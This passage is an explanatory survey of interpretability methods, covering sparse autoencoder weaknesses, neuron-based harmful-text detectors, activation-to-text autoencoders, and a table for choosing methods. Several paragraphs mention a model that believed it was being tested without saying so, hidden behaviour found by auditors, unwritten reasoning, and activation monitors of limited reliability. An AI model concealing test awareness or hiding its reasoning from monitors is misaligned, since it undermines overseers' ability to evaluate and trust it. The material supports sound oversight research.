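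### What sparse autoencoders lose

An SAE only approximates the layer it describes. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one into a language model usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Newer SAEs may do better, but anyone who traces a circuit through one still has to allow for the part of the activations it didn't reproduce, an error term that isn't needed when working with the neurons directly.

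The features also depend on how the SAE was trained. Barez and colleagues list several problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training starts from different random weights. Splitting occurs when a wider SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Absorption is harder to notice. For example, a feature for animals might not activate on "dog" because a separate dog feature activates instead. The animal feature's page would still show only animals, so the reader would have no reason to suspect that dogs were missing.

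SAEs have also done poorly against simpler methods. *AxBench* (2025) compared methods for steering a model (changing its behaviour in a chosen direction) and for detecting concepts in its activations. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt steered models best, and SAEs were not competitive at either task. Google DeepMind's researchers found that on new kinds of prompt, classifiers built on SAE features were less reliable at recognising harmful requests than an ordinary classifier trained on the activations. By December 2025, the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving practical problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

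Neurons do only somewhat better by this standard. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons as detectors of harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons were generally more accurate than keyword search but usually less accurate than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models given extra training, because each neuron can be compared with the same neuron in the original model.

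### Turning activity into text

Some researchers now translate a model's activations directly into sentences instead of studying neurons or SAE features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a residual stream vector and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the vector. The short text is a bottleneck, like the small number of active features in an SAE.

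The method helped Anthropic examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. Confirmation is necessary because the training never directly rewards a description for being true, so a description could include a plausible detail that the second copy does not use.

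Over the year to December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from complete accounts of how models work to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that models do a growing amount of reasoning without writing it down. Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier than fully describing its mechanisms. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these translations, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

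### Choosing what to study

The choice depends mostly on what someone already has: a particular neuron, a particular output, or a property they want to find.

| Question | Language model | Image network |
|---|---|---|
| What does this neuron respond to? | Its page, then text edits | Its page, then drawn or edited images |
| What produced this output? | Trace a circuit of neurons, then study the strongest | Trace the channels, then study the strongest |
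| What else does this layer represent? | SAE features | SAE features |
| Does the network register a property for which there are labelled examples? | A trained classifier | A trained classifier |
| What was the model considering when it acted? | A text description of its activity, with independent checks | Not applicable to an ordinary classifier |

When explaining a specific output, it makes sense to try neurons before SAE features. A neuron circuit needs no extra training and leaves nothing out of the model's calculation, and in a popular model many of its neurons will already have descriptions. A neuron's output weights deserve as much attention as its top examples, because they can make a confusing neuron easy to understand, as with "John". If the circuit contains hundreds of neurons that make no sense separately, SAE features may summarise them better, provided someone has trained a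 good SAE for that layer.

SAE features are more useful than single neurons when nobody knows what to look for, or when a property seems to have no neuron of its own. Someone who finds a promising feature should still test it by editing the text and look for cases it ought to cover but misses. If labelled examples are available, a trained classifier is a more sensible first choice for a harmful-text filter than either neurons or features, because it will probably work better and take less time.

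Starting with single neurons makes more sense in image networks, especially in the early layers, where a researcher can draw a series of test images. SAEs can then fill gaps, as they did with the missing curve orientations. For the late layers of InceptionV1, the choice of network may matter more than the choice between neurons and SAE features. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the original last layer, but 99 to 100% were easy to interpret after retraining with modern architectural improvements at the same size and on the same data. Cammarata also rejects the network's best-known example of superposition, in which a car detector seems to spread into dog neurons, because no later neuron appears to use that combination to recover the car. Someone who only needs an image classifier with understandable parts should therefore consider retraining the network before fitting an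 SAE to the original.
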